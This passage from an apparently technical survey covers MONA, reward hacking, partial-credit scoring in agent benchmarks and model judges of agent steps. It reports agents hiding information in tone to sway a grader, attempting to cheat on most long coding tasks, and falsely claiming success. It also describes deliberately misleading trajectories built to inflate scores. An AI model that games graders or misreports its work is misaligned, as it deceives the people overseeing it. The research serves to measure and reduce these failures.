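One way to try to improve the forecasts is to let a model finish the task and use the result as approval. Farquhar and colleagues did this on the loan task, with a frozen model making the decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it.

They therefore rule out step labels made from sampled continuations, such as those in *Math-Shepherd*. The same reasoning rules out the credit that GiGPO and ProVer compute, since both pass on any error in the final reward. The theorem of Jia and colleagues doesn't show which kind of supervision to choose, because it only compares how much data each kind needs when the rewards are right.

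Delegating the forecast can cause the same problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a loan summary would score, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

A developer using MONA can still measure whether the finished agent succeeds, preferably with a test that the agent can't influence, as the researchers did with their independent programming tests. The developer just can't use those results to assign credit for each step. MONA therefore doesn't contradict the lesson of the heart-drug trials, where doctors relied on a surrogate that nobody had checked against deaths.

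### Good plans that the overseer can't recognize

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would probably never have learned this move, known as Move 37, because an overseer would not have approved it.

Suppose an overseer expects plan A to succeed 60% of the time and plan B 30%, but B actually succeeds 90% of the time. MONA chooses A, and if the forecast for A is right, it succeeds 30 percentage points less often than it would have with B. This difference is its surrogate regret. Ordinary training would find B after enough attempts, whether B is actually a better plan or gets its 90% by interfering with the grader. MONA avoids B in both cases because the overseer can't tell the two cases apart.

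MONA can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately forecasts how well an expert would do after each action, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. This is because the agent picks the action with the best forecast at every step, while the expert may pick a worse one. If approval instead accurately forecasts how well the best possible policy would do, MONA finds a policy that is just as good. Both proofs assume perfect optimization and perfect forecasts, so they don't show how well MONA would do with a real overseer.

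In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Steven Byrnes agrees that this approach stops training from rewarding harmful actions for their results. But he expects a very large loss of capability, and doubts that a powerful AI trained this way could do anything significant. One problem is that the overseer may lack the context to judge a step. For example, an agent designing an aircraft might propose asking a bolt supplier about the temperature used to treat its steel. To reward that proposal properly, the overseer would have to recognize it as the useful one among thousands that look similar, which could mean redoing much of the project.

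Actions that gather information are even harder to judge. If an agent proposes spending $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule, the overseer can't see whether it is really unsure. MONA rewards requests that seem informative to the overseer, which may not be the ones that would help the agent.

Farquhar and colleagues partly answer Byrnes's objection. They note that evaluating a plan is usually easier than inventing it, that the agent can explain its reasons, and that an overseer can spend far longer on a judgment in training than would be practical in use. They also acknowledge that explanations give the agent more opportunity to mislead. The objection is strong for original research but much weaker for the expense claim, where an accountant could easily see why the agent should look up an account code.

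Byrnes also argues that an agent might develop long-term goals of its own under this training, because thinking about the future helps it predict what the overseer will approve. MONA removes a reward for pursuing such goals across steps, but it can't guarantee that none will form. Byrnes is writing about future systems that learn more like human brains, and warns that the argument may not apply to language models.

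### Reward hacking in longer tasks

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the agents of the time because they thought better monitoring would be enough until agents became much more capable. *SpecBench* (2026), which measures how far coding agents' validation scores overstate what they have achieved, suggests that longer tasks make the problem worse. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for projects under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points for those over 25,000. More capable models had smaller gaps.

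*SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on programming tasks that take hours and found that they attempted to cheat in 15 of 20 tasks. Some attempts took more than 30 steps, but none earned any reward. Training on those results would not have reinforced the cheating, so a final check that is hard to fool can sometimes make MONA unnecessary.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, partly blames reward hacking on supervising only outcomes and lists rewards for individual tool calls among the remedies. The MONA experiments suggest that such rewards aren't enough by themselves, because ordinary training also had step rewards and still led to reward hacking.

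Nobody has yet shown that MONA works with a realistic overseer on long tasks. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid game with one that had learned from examples. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that fails this often has little chance to cheat. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath's overseer had also learned from examples of the unwanted behavior, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognize it.

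One of MONA's developers later co-wrote *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), which tests a method that does learn from results. The method revises a model's written instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. When the reward had a loophole, the revised instructions described in plain language how to exploit it. Deleting those passages before using the model reduced the unwanted behavior and kept the legitimate gains. A person has to recognize the bad instructions, but can do so after seeing what training produced, whereas MONA's overseer has to judge each action in advance.

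## Checkpoints and partial credit in computer-use benchmarks

Checkpoints don't have to meet as high a standard for tracking progress and comparing agents as they do for training. Even so, ranking agents by partial credit can produce a different order than ranking them by completed tasks, and some scoring rules give credit for work that the agent later undid.

### How OSWorld 2.0 awards partial credit

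The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the first version. The tasks include the 493-step expense claim and run partly on 31 websites that the developers host themselves, such as copies of email, banking and team chat services. In ten tasks, new information arrives while the agent works. For example, a manager posts purchasing rules in a team chat, then raises the hardware budget and changes the approved vendor, so an agent that stops reading the chat will fill in the wrong order.

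The checkpoints, an average of 27.25 per task, test only the final state, not the order of the work, because many tasks have several valid solutions. For example, an agent can start filling in a claim form before finding the receipts without losing credit, as long as the final claim is correct. However, the score doesn't show when an agent went wrong. Finding that out would require humans or models to label individual steps.

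Most checkpoints are programs that inspect files and website records. For properties that need judgment, such as whether an email suits its purpose, a model answers a list of yes/no questions. Model judges decide 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score on any one task. The developers accepted a judge's instructions only if the judge consistently distinguished correct results from similar-looking wrong ones.

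Checkpoints can have loopholes. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the checkpoint tests only the waypoints, a driving route through the same waypoints would also pass. To find such problems, two people solved each task independently, coding agents wrote tests for ways to cheat, and the developers read the runs of several strong models. The developers also looked for correct answers that lost points for reasons such as harmless formatting.

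Agents can cause damage that no checkpoint measures. One agent pushed a project to a code repository but also published a secret key from the project's files. The developers check for such side effects on some tasks and report them separately from the score.

### Two rankings of the same agents

The developers tested nine combinations of model and tool setting, allowing up to 500 steps per task. In the batched setting, the agent can make several tool calls in one step.

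| Model and setting | Tasks completed | Partial score | Rank by completion | Rank by partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single | 8.3% | 41.5% | 6 | 6 |
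| MiniMax M3, single | 4.6% | 22.3% | 7 (tied) | 7 |
| Kimi 2.6, single | 4.6% | 22.1% | 7 (tied) | 8 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, single | 2.8% | 21.5% | 9 | 9 |

The rank correlation between partial scores and completion rates is 0.88, mainly because both measures separate strong agents from weak ones. Among the top five agents, it is only 0.30. Four of these five have partial scores within 0.6 points of each other, although their completion rates range from 13.0% to 18.5%. That is a difference of six tasks out of 108, so chance may explain part of the disagreement. A small bias in the model judge could also reorder partial scores this close, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes from the same company as the leading agents.

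A developer who wants to improve an agent cares whether a change that raises the partial score also raises completion, a property called trial-level surrogacy. Batching raised Opus 4.7's completion by 4.3 points but barely changed its partial score. It raised Opus 4.8's partial score by 5.5 points but its completion by only 2.1. A developer who looked only at partial scores would conclude that batching did almost nothing for Opus 4.7 and helped Opus 4.8 a lot.

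At its best setting, Opus 4.8 generated six times as many tokens per task as GPT-5.5. Its partial score was about 10% higher, and its completion rate was more than 50% higher. These figures suggest the reverse of one heading in the paper, which claims that extra inference raises partial credit but not completion. However, the models are different, so the comparison can't show that the extra tokens caused the higher scores.

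### Checkpoints every half hour

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* grades each run every 30 minutes for three hours, so it can detect progress that an agent later loses. It tests 15 models on 77 command-line tasks, 46 of them from the first version.

In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were on games and puzzles, where a bad move can spoil a good position. Gains were more common, with 267 of 693 runs improving by more than 0.05 after the first half hour. Sixty runs reached the passing score of 0.95 only after that point.

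The ranking also depends on the time limit. With a limit of one hour instead of three, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 would have come ninth instead of fourth. It needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, compared with 68 for second-placed GPT-5.6-sol, but each of its steps took 141 seconds. A checkpoint at a fixed time therefore partly measures how quickly a model responds.

A developer could use such checkpoints to decide which runs to stop. The third hour accounted for 51% of estimated spending but only 21% of the solved tasks. The agents' own reports would be a poor guide, because 92% of their claims to have finished came from runs that never passed. But stopping every unfinished run would lose some successes, since 38 runs reached the passing score after at least one hour without it. The one-hour score would be the tailoring variable, the measure used to decide whether a run continues. The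 cleanest test of a stopping rule would randomly assign runs to stop or continue at that point, as in a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART).

Thirty of the new tasks ask the agent to reproduce a program's behavior from examples. On these tasks, the average pass/fail score was 0.221 and the average partial score was 0.653. The developers conclude that pass/fail grading discards substantial progress. That is probably true, but the size of the gap depends on how many points they assigned to each of six stages, and a score of 0.65 does not necessarily mean that 65% of the work is done.

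### Why stage scores need not multiply

It is tempting to predict the success rate on a long task by multiplying the success rates of its stages. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, use this product as a baseline and study how far real runs depart from it. Let qᵢ be an agent's chance of passing stage i when it starts from a prepared state in which all earlier stages are complete. The prediction for the whole task is

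P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If an agent passes the first stage 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time, the prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Suppose it actually finishes 30% of full runs. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

Γ = log(P_expected / P_observed) = log(0.72 / 0.30) ≈ 0.88

A residual of zero means the stages predict the full run correctly. A positive residual means the agent does worse than predicted. A negative residual means it does better, perhaps because it learns from feedback or recovers from mistakes.

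A low success rate on a long task doesn't by itself imply a positive residual. An agent that makes each of four independent repairs 80% of the time will complete all four 41% of the time, just because it has more chances to fail. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something besides the number of repairs must be lowering its success rate.

The residual can be split by stage. Let rᵢ be the chance of passing stage i in a full run, given that the agent passed the earlier ones. Then

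Γ = log(q₁ / r₁) + log(q₂ / r₂) + … + log(qₙ / rₙ)

Suppose the agent in the first example still passes stage 1 in 90% of full runs, but then passes stage 2 only a third of the time. Stage 1 contributes zero and stage 2 contributes the whole 0.88. The cause may still lie in stage 1 if the agent wrote code that passed the stage 1 tests but lacked something stage 2 needed.

Multiplying average stage pass rates can also underestimate success when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent always passes both stages of easy tasks and passes each stage of hard tasks half the time. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, its average pass rate is 75% at each stage. Multiplying the two averages predicts 56% success, but the true rate is the average of 100% and 25%, or 62.5%. Peng and colleagues therefore multiply within each task before averaging. The error can be much larger in OSWorld 2.0. If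 the best agent passed each of 27 checkpoints independently 55% of the time, it would complete about one task in ten million. It completes a fifth of the tasks, because it gets some entirely right and others mostly wrong.

Estimating the residual also takes many runs. With 100 attempts at each stage and 100 full runs, the estimate of 0.88 would have a standard error of about 0.16. If only three of the 100 full runs had succeeded, the standard error would be about 0.57. Long tasks tend to have success rates in this range.

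### From 93.2% to 21.1% on scikit-learn

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt part of the history of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each a group of code changes that together serve one development goal. It tested agents on independent work, where they start each milestone from the project's real code at that point, and on continuous work, where they build on whatever they wrote before.

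On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on independent milestones and 21.1% in continuous work, the largest drop of any project. Across all seven projects, scores exceeded 80% on independent milestones, and the best continuous score was 38.03%.

These percentages are not success rates, so they can't go straight into the formula for the residual. Each milestone's score combines two quantities:

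recall = required tests fixed / required tests

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose a milestone requires 20 tests to start passing, and the agent fixes 18 of them but breaks 60 others. Recall is 0.90, precision is 19/79 = 0.24, and the score is 0.38. Milestones have about 17 required tests on average and more than 6,000 that must keep passing, so one careless change can remove most of the credit for a nearly complete feature.

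In continuous work, recall grew steadily while precision leveled off. The agents could still add features, but they did not stop old ones from breaking. Deng and colleagues also traced failures that passed from one milestone to the next, so a single unrepaired fault may lower many later scores. It is unclear how much of the drop on scikit-learn comes from many separate faults and how much from a few with lasting effects.

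The score is also only weakly correlated with complete success, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across the 15 configurations. The highest-scoring configuration, which used Claude Opus 4.6, completed 8.5% of milestones, while one using Gemini 3 Pro scored only 24.3% but completed the most, at 13.4%.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 chains of related bugs, usually three to a chain. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when all earlier bugs had the correct fix, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own fixes. Later bugs were no harder in themselves. With correct earlier fixes in place, GPT-5.5 fixed 76% of third bugs, compared with 61% of first bugs. It fixed only 28% of third bugs when it had to build on its own earlier work.

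Agents fixed every bug in a chain only slightly less often when they worked continuously (17.0% of chains) than when each bug had a correct start (20.0%). Using the 20.0% figure as P_expected gives a residual of about 0.16. An agent's own mistakes thus seem to lower its scores mostly in chains that it has already failed. Average stage scores can fall by more than a third while the chance of finishing a chain falls by much less, so the residual on scikit-learn could also be small despite the drop there.

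A positive residual still has several possible explanations. Earlier edits may leave the code in a bad state, a long record of past work may distract the model, or the agent may forget the goal, skip tests or fail to recover from an error. Jin and colleagues found some support for the first explanation. When they could trace a later failure to a file that an earlier fix should have changed correctly, missing edits outnumbered excess ones by about nine to one. Letting the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next made almost no difference to the average share of bugs fixed, which was 36.9% with the earlier conversation and 36.5% without it.

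An agent may fix a bug when it starts from correct code but fail when it starts from its own. Attributing every such failure to accumulated errors goes too far, because agents sometimes fail the same task on a second try even without accumulated errors. Peng and colleagues warn about a similar mistake in SWE-Marathon, where none of the 71 runs that compressed their history partway through succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have caused failures, or runs that were already in trouble may have lasted long enough to need it. Rerunning the same tasks with and without compression would help distinguish these explanations.

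### Credit for progress that did not last

Partial credit also depends on when the grader checks for milestones. Some scoring rules give credit as soon as the agent reaches a milestone and never take it back. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) measured how much such a rule can overstate progress.

A run with a higher score may have achieved more, so Yang and colleagues built pairs of trajectories with equal real progress. In their tasks, agents create, change, delete and restore records to meet three to five conditions. A private program accepted a pair only if the same conditions held at the end of both runs and the agent deserved credit for the same ones, so any difference in score within a pair is inflation.

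A language model had three attempts at writing a misleading trajectory for each of 18 tasks, which produced matched pairs for 15. A rule that credits the highest level of progress ever reached gave the misleading runs 0.252 more on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.154 to 0.351). The extra credit went to progress that the agent had reversed by the end. A scorer can also wrongly credit an agent with someone else's work. Tracking who did what changed none of the main results, but only four tasks were designed to test it.

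Yang and colleagues also took 14 honest runs and undid part of the work. The rule missed all 14 rollbacks because it takes a maximum, which can never fall. They compared the rule with several alternatives.

| Scoring method | Average error on honest runs | Mean inflation | Rollbacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest progress ever reached | 0 | 0.252 | 0 of 14 |
| Conditions that hold at the end | 0 | 0 | 14 of 14 |
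| Model judge given the task's conditions | 0.036 | 0.022 | 10 of 14 |
| Model judge with its own checklist | 0.041 | 0.017 | 12 of 14 |
| Pass/fail | 0.540 | 0 | Not compared |

Scoring the current state is the best fix here, but its perfect results were guaranteed because it uses the same conditions as the program that matched the pairs. A real benchmark has no such certified list. The judge with its own checklist was a more realistic test, since a model wrote the checklist from the task instructions alone and could not change it afterward. Of 79 conditions, 49 matched the official ones exactly, and nine were missing or only implied. When the attacking model targeted the judges directly, inflation rose to 0.069 for the judge with the official conditions and 0.048 for the one with its own checklist.

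The attacks were deliberate, so 0.252 doesn't estimate how much ordinary agents gain. Agents can also lose progress without an attacker, as they did in the 65 declining runs on the command-line tasks. A rule that never withdraws credit would have hidden those declines. Used as a training reward, it could also repeat the mistake of the bicycle experiment, which didn't penalize riding away from the goal.

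### Checklists tied to the task

Most existing benchmarks have a final test but no checkpoints, and writing 27 of them for every task is expensive. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) have a language model write a checklist from the task's instructions and its official test. The model writes the list before anyone scores a run, so it can't fit the list to a particular attempt. Each item must quote the instructions word for word, and a program rejects items whose quotation isn't in the instructions or whose test doesn't exist. For 87 tasks, this produced 713 items, 82% of which corresponded to an existing test.

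A second model then reads the record of each run and answers yes, no or "not enough evidence" for each item. It may rely on displayed files and tool outputs but not on the agent's claims. The score is the number of yes answers divided by the total number of yes and no answers.

Three failed runs on one spreadsheet task met three, five and nine of the nine items. The third run failed because its saved file did not pass the official test, even though the record supported every item. Qin and colleagues add the official result as a tenth item, which lowers that run's score from 1.0 to 0.9. This prevents a failed run from getting full marks, but a user who needs a working spreadsheet might consider 0.9 far too generous.

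The checklist was moderately good at telling successful runs from failed ones. In a random pair of one successful and one failed run, the successful run had the higher checklist score about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. Having a model judge the whole run at once gave 62%, and guessing would give 50%. Checklist scores also matched people's assessments of progress in 96 runs better than the whole-run judgments did.

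Qin and colleagues then compared runs with and without written instructions for a skill. In 879 pairs, both runs had the same pass/fail result. The checklist score rose by more than 0.10 with the instructions in 20.9% of these pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. They interpret these changes as effects that pass/fail grading hides. But two runs of an unchanged agent would also differ, and chance alone would produce nearly equal numbers of gains and losses. Scoring repeated runs without the instructions would show how much of the difference is noise.

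## How well people and models judge single agent steps

Several of the methods above need a person or model to judge single steps. DM-PRM rewards steps that a decision model rates highly, ProVer uses a model judge to pick the stretch to test, and MONA needs an overseer to recognize a good action before seeing its result. Researchers can test such judgments by comparing them with labels from people, as ProcessBench does for mathematics. Two datasets from 2026 do this for agents.

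### Human labels for 8,509 steps

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 trajectories from five models that each attempted the same 200 tasks. The tasks are split equally among four benchmarks. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, GAIA requires web research, BFCL tests tool calls over several turns, and τ²-bench has the agent serve customers under a company's rules. The runs are short, averaging 8.5 agent steps.

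People gave every step one of three labels:

- **+1:** the step is correct and moves the task forward.
- **0:** the step is reasonable but changes little, such as opening a valid link that returns an error.
- **−1:** the step is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's output, breaking a rule or repeating a failed action unchanged.

The neutral label is there because agents often have to try things to learn how an environment works. With only two labels, a sensible search that found nothing would have to count as either progress or a mistake.

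After a wrong step, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. If an agent misreads an order number at step 4, looks up that order at step 5 and offers a refund for it at step 6, all three steps get −1, although the last two would have been fine with the right number. If the agent corrects the mistake at step 7, that step gets +1.

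Two people labeled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Random labels in the same proportions would agree on about 53%. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, was 0.767. But the labelers could see suggested labels from three models, which may have made their answers more alike. A separate group labeled 100 of the runs without these suggestions and matched the original labels on 84% of steps, which is probably a fairer estimate of how well people agree unaided.

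The labels also show how often GRPO would misplace credit. In successful runs, 4% to 14% of steps were wrong, depending on the benchmark, and GRPO would reinforce them. In failed runs, between a quarter and nearly two thirds of steps were correct, and GRPO would penalize them.

### Why stopping early looks good

The smallest of the five models, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. On hard tasks it tended to stop soon after making an error, so the error affected fewer later steps.

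Suppose two agents fail the same task. Agent A takes three correct steps, makes a mistake and gives up. Agent B takes six correct steps, makes a mistake and then takes five more steps that depend on it. 75% of A's steps are correct (3 of 4), compared with 50% of B's (6 of 12), although B got twice as far before its first mistake.

Long strings of −1 labels also distort judges' scores. Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which a judge gives the same label as the people. A judge that approves everything in both runs scores 9 out of 16, or 56%, without finding either mistake. First-error accuracy is the share of runs on which the judge picks the same first wrong step as the people, or agrees that there is none. The judge that approves everything scores zero on this measure. A judge that finds both mistakes but approves B's last five steps scores 100%, compared with 69% on step accuracy.

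Fan and colleagues present first-error accuracy as a solution to the problem of early stopping, but it measures the judge's accuracy and doesn't change the agents' scores of 75% and 50%. A developer could compare the agents better by counting the correct steps each took before its first mistake, or the tasks each completed.

### Judges that approve too much

The researchers tested 20 model judges, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. The table compares the two versions of five models (Gemini's first version reasoned minimally):

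| Judge | Step accuracy, without → with reasoning | First-error accuracy, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% → 81.6% | 55.0% → 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4% → 75.9% | 56.8% → 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% → 72.8% | 55.2% → 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1% → 71.0% | 58.3% → 57.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% → 63.2% | 40.7% → 46.0% |

The best judge's step accuracy was 81.6%, close to the 84% that people reached without suggestions. Finding the first mistake is much harder. On the longest quarter of runs, first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points and step accuracy by 4 to 13. Even these runs are far shorter than the 493-step expense claim.

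The two judges that the researchers examined most closely, Gemini and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave +1 too often. They were least accurate on neutral steps, which they often labeled as progress. Whether a search was useful may depend on what the agent later does with the results, so the step alone gives a judge little evidence. Using these labels as rewards would reinforce activity that is merely harmless, much as the simple rule in the ALFWorld experiment did.

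Reasoning also helps when models judge single answers. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found that a 4-billion-parameter model picked the better of two answers 65.6% of the time without reasoning and 84.0% with it. Fast decision models such as Jev, which DM-PRM uses, write no reasoning. The strongest of them matched GPT-5.6 run without reasoning on ordinary comparisons but trailed it by 10 to 12 points on long inputs.

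### Feasibility, progress and completion

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the question of whether a step is good into smaller questions. They divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which the agent must finish before starting the next. For every step, human annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. The annotators were not allowed to use language models, and each task took a person 5 to 20 hours to label.

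The table compares answers from a second person and from the strongest judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, with these labels. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each possible answer, so always giving the more common answer results in a low score.

| Question | Second person | Judge, no reasoning | Judge, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal? | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Is it feasible? | 91.6 | 67.5 | 61.9 |
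| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 69.5 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 67.8 | 94.3 |

When it reasons, the judge almost matches people on completion, but it is still about 20 points behind them on progress and 30 on feasibility. The score for each question includes only cases where the judge answered the previous question correctly, which may inflate the completion score. But over whole runs, the judge was right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the second person.

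People also agreed less with each other on feasibility and progress, and some cases are hard for anyone to judge. A menu option that doesn't exist looks the same as one in a submenu the agent hasn't opened. If a step adds both a feature and a bug to a program, a judge could defend either answer on progress.

More reasoning made the judge worse at assessing feasibility because it answered "not feasible" less often. The rate fell from 9.7% without reasoning to 5.1% with maximum reasoning, while people gave that answer 15.3% of the time.

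A developer can therefore trust this judge to count finished subgoals, which is enough to track an agent's progress. Wang and colleagues suggest that their work could later supply step rewards for training, but those rewards would have to rely on the judge's assessments of progress at each step, which are much less reliable.

### Training a step judge on outcomes alone

Human step labels can improve a judge. *AgentProcessBench* trained a model on 800 of its labeled runs and raised the model's step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. Such labels are expensive. TIPS, the method by Fan and colleagues, is attractive because it did well on ProcessBench without them, using only outcome labels.

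In TIPS, a model reads a finished attempt, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and then predicts whether the attempt succeeded. It gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and nobody checks the step labels. GRPO then reinforces or penalizes the whole response. If checking steps carefully leads to better predictions, training should favor it.

The researchers also prove when this has to work. Let D be the final outcome, Y the true step labels, R what the model can tell before it reasons, and Z the reasoning it writes. If the model's predictions are wrong with probability P, then

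I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − h(P) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is how much information, in bits, the reasoning contains about the step labels. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, h(P) is the uncertainty of an event with probability P, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if someone revealed every step label.

Suppose the model gives success a 50% chance before it reasons (1 bit), and its predictions after it reasons are wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits). In mathematics, the step labels nearly determine whether the answer is right, so the last term is close to zero and the reasoning must contain about 0.53 bits about the steps. For an agent, suppose someone who knew every label would still guess the outcome wrong 20% of the time. The last term is then 0.72 bits and the right side is negative, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the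 reasoning contains any information about the steps.

The results fit this account. For the 4-billion-parameter model that reasons at length, TIPS raised F1 on ProcessBench by 25 points. On *AgentProcessBench*, it raised the same model's first-error accuracy by only 5.4 points, from 43.7% to 49.1%. These gains aren't strictly comparable because the two measures differ. But the researchers also found that a given improvement in predicting outcomes improved step judgments more in mathematics than in agent tasks.

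Their explanation is that agents often fail by leaving something out, gathering too little evidence or searching without result, and these failures need not involve a clearly wrong step. For example, the travel agent correctly looked up the booking but never recorded the request for a quiet room. A judge can learn to predict such failures without learning which step caused them.

Even in mathematics, outcome predictions can be a poor substitute for step labels. When one older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained, its outcome predictions improved quickly, but its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined. It had apparently learned a shortcut for recognizing wrong solutions. Written reasoning also seems essential, since a version of TIPS that wrote only the labels gained 0.7 points on ProcessBench, compared with 13.9 for the same model when it also wrote out its reasoning.

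### A judge that flags everything

A judge can also seem good at catching faulty runs even if it can't tell them from sound ones. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk where a scripted agent always follows the procedure. A program inserts a single fault into copies of these runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, so each faulty run differs from its original only by that fault.

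The usual measure is recall, the share of faulty runs that the judge flags. Mohammadi pairs each faulty run with the clean run it was made from, and subtracts the share of clean runs flagged from the share of faulty runs flagged. The result is called paired discrimination. The subtraction is needed because a judge can get high recall by flagging almost every run. One 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of 400 runs, so it had 99% recall but could not tell faulty runs from clean ones.

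A 14-billion-parameter judge received only the customer's request and the agent's last reply. On four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, its recall was between 34% and 76%, but its paired discrimination was zero because its input was the same as in the clean runs. When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

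But this judge rarely checked the reply. Another type of fault added one of four invented promises to the reply. The judge caught the promise about a voucher all eight times, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent claimed to have canceled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge went through the steps and concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly.

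The step-checking judge also did worse on natural mistakes than on inserted ones. Mohammadi let a model run the support desk for 60 cases, and a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The judge flagged six of them, although it had caught 44 of 50 inserted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded as if it had solved the problem.

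### False success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls it false success when an agent claims to have finished but the records show otherwise. Among 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench, 36% were false successes. The share was nearly half in airline and retail tasks.

Advani used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well judges separate false successes from real ones. This is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. For example, if two false successes score 0.7 and 0.3, and two real successes score 0.4 and 0.2, the false success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

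Across five judges and several prompts, the highest score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification instead, so missing instructions don't explain the low scores. The judges seem to have relied on confident language. Among failed runs, they rated those where the agent admitted failure as much more likely to have failed than those where it falsely claimed success. Most of these judges are older than the agents they graded, and current ones may do better.

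A simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If reviewers looked at the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious, they would catch 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. Advani had identified false successes partly by phrases in the closing message, which might have made them easy for the classifier to detect, but it did almost as well without that message. It transferred poorly between airline and retail tasks, with an AUROC below 0.70. It would also make a poor training reward, since an agent could learn to avoid the telltale words.

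### Reducing over-crediting

One remedy for over-crediting (passing a run that failed) is to let the judge look at more than the transcript. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges tools to search the web and inspect files, databases and applications after a run. The tools raised F1 by 0.13 on average, to 0.72, which is still far from reliable.

Another approach is to improve the judge's instructions. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly revise a scoring rubric after seeing runs that the judge had got wrong. On 52 failed runs from an earlier version of τ²-bench, the new rubric cut false passes from nine to six, a reduction of a third, although the paper describes it as roughly half. Overall accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.4%, a difference of three runs that chance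 could explain. With either rubric, the judge passed only two of ten successful runs, and a judge that failed every run would have been 83.9% accurate.

Sometimes a judge notices a problem but the system doesn't act on it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch of test conversations and none of 23 defects in another. It mostly missed faults that span several turns, such as losing track of the cart. But in 125 of 220 later conversations, the judge wrote notes about possible bugs. The scoring rubric had no category for most of them, and the gate didn't use the judge's scores.

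Judges can also err in the other direction. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of web agents, judges' sensitivity fell from 84–88% on the shortest third of runs to 18–48% on the longest third, so their error rates differ between agents whose runs differ in length.

### Choosing among eight attempts

Even imperfect step labels can help a judge choose among several attempts. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan and colleagues tested three ways for a judge to pick one of eight attempts at each GAIA question. The judge could take the first attempt it believed had succeeded, take the one with the largest share of good steps, or use the step labels to choose among the attempts it believed had succeeded.

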